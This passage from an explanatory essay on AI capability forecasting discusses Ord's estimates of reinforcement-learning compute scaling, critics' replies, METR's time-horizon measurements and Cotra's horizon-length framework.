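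Ord then estimated how much more RL compute would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Work on board games by Jones and by Epoch suggested to him that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. As before, he doubled the number of tenfold increases, here from three to six, which gives a million times more RL compute.

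This last figure is much less well supported than the 10,000. Epoch's Hex experiments, described earlier, gave very different exchange rates for weak and strong agents. Applying Ord's doubling to those rates gives a range from about 600 to 2.5 million times the RL compute, and nobody knows which rate applies to language models.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because it started from so little compute. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 percent to the total. Once the two are equal, increasing RL tenfold makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected that another 10 or 100 times the RL compute would bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, and that gains would then no longer come from small additions to total compute. Later progress would have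 to come mostly from more inference, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

### Replies to Ord

Online critics mostly accepted that RL scales worse than pre-training but disputed how much worse, and whether inference could replace RL. One objected that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping, so a model with no RL wouldn't match a reasoning model by thinking 100 times longer. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful but argued that this supports his point, because users then have to pay for the longer reasoning. The critic expected users to pay willingly for longer and more valuable tasks, but Ord doubted that ordinary subscribers would pay 1,000 times as much.

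Ord had linked RL's poor scaling to how little a model learns from each FLOP, since it gets a single reward for a long attempt. A more technical objection was that a constant-factor loss of efficiency would shift RL's line sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A flatter line means that efficiency falls during training.

Longer answers could cause such a fall. Ord pointed to DeepSeek's R1, whose answers grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the updates. This alone would make the line half as steep as with answers of constant length.

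The critic also attributed the result to a shortage of data. RL compute started from such a small base that companies could increase it much faster than they could build new problems and training environments, so models may have overfitted to the existing ones. The critic expected companies to put more money into data as compute becomes the larger expense, which should bring the slope closer to that of pre-training. The critic guessed that RL would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute for an improvement that takes pre-training 100 times more. Ord's charts can't settle this, because they don't show how the amount of training data changed. In Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped law, the model, the batch size and the length of answers all affect the ceiling, which is another reason not to extend one company's trend line very far.

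### Measured progress

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress with time horizons. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) defines a time horizon as the task length at which a fitted statistical model predicts a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. Cotra's horizons instead measure the experience needed for feedback.

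Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

This steady growth is compatible with Ord's exchange rate because it covers years when companies used little RL or could still scale it up cheaply, and he expected a slowdown only after one or two more jumps. Time horizons also combine gains from RL, pre-training, better algorithms and longer reasoning. Measuring them at a fixed inference budget would be a better test, since Ord predicts that RL alone adds little under that condition.

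Slower growth in compute could still hold back progress in later years. Whitfill and colleagues modelled how time horizons would change if compute growth slowed before 2030. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute would limit time horizons both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

### When experience is the limit

In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's framework, compute is the key bottleneck, and Whitfill and colleagues make time horizons depend on compute and algorithms. But Cotra's formula also implies an amount of experience, equal to compute divided by F. With the values used above, a brain-sized model needs about 650 trillion data points. At a horizon of one year, this is 650 trillion years of experience, which would take everyone now alive about 80,000 years to supply.

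Cotra recognised this difficulty and imagined many copies of an agent competing and cooperating in simulated worlds that run far faster than real time, with people supplying only a tiny share of the data. Craftax shows that this works when the rules of a world are simple enough to program, but simulating years of business or scientific work accurately would be much harder. Larger networks wouldn't solve the problem. Hilton and colleagues' fits imply that even with unlimited compute, an agent would need 9 to 38 percent of the compute-optimal number of interactions. That would cut the experience needed by a factor of 11 at most, compared with the factor of a million that comes from the horizon.

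The best reply is that very little of the training needs a long horizon. Cotra gives the example of an agent that must learn to control a complicated body and then walk left for 10,000 steps to earn a reward. Learning to control the body takes many examples with quick feedback, while learning to keep going left is simple and takes few examples. If one example in a thousand has a horizon of 10,000 steps and the rest have a horizon of one, the average is only 11. She notes that OpenAI's Dota 2 agent played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts far longer.

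However, the average is very sensitive to the mix. Cotra also tried a model that gives each successive band of horizons a fixed share of the remaining data, with each band ten times longer than the last. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

Language models have so far learned mostly from text, with feedback on every token, and then from RL on problems that a program can check. Their time horizons have grown exponentially with far less experience than a one-year horizon would imply. This is good evidence that compute was the tighter limit for METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks whose results can be tested within minutes. It is weaker evidence about work whose results take months to appear and which no program can check. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* proposes testing this by training models on the same task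 with several methods and with rewards that arrive after different delays, then comparing the compute each one needs.
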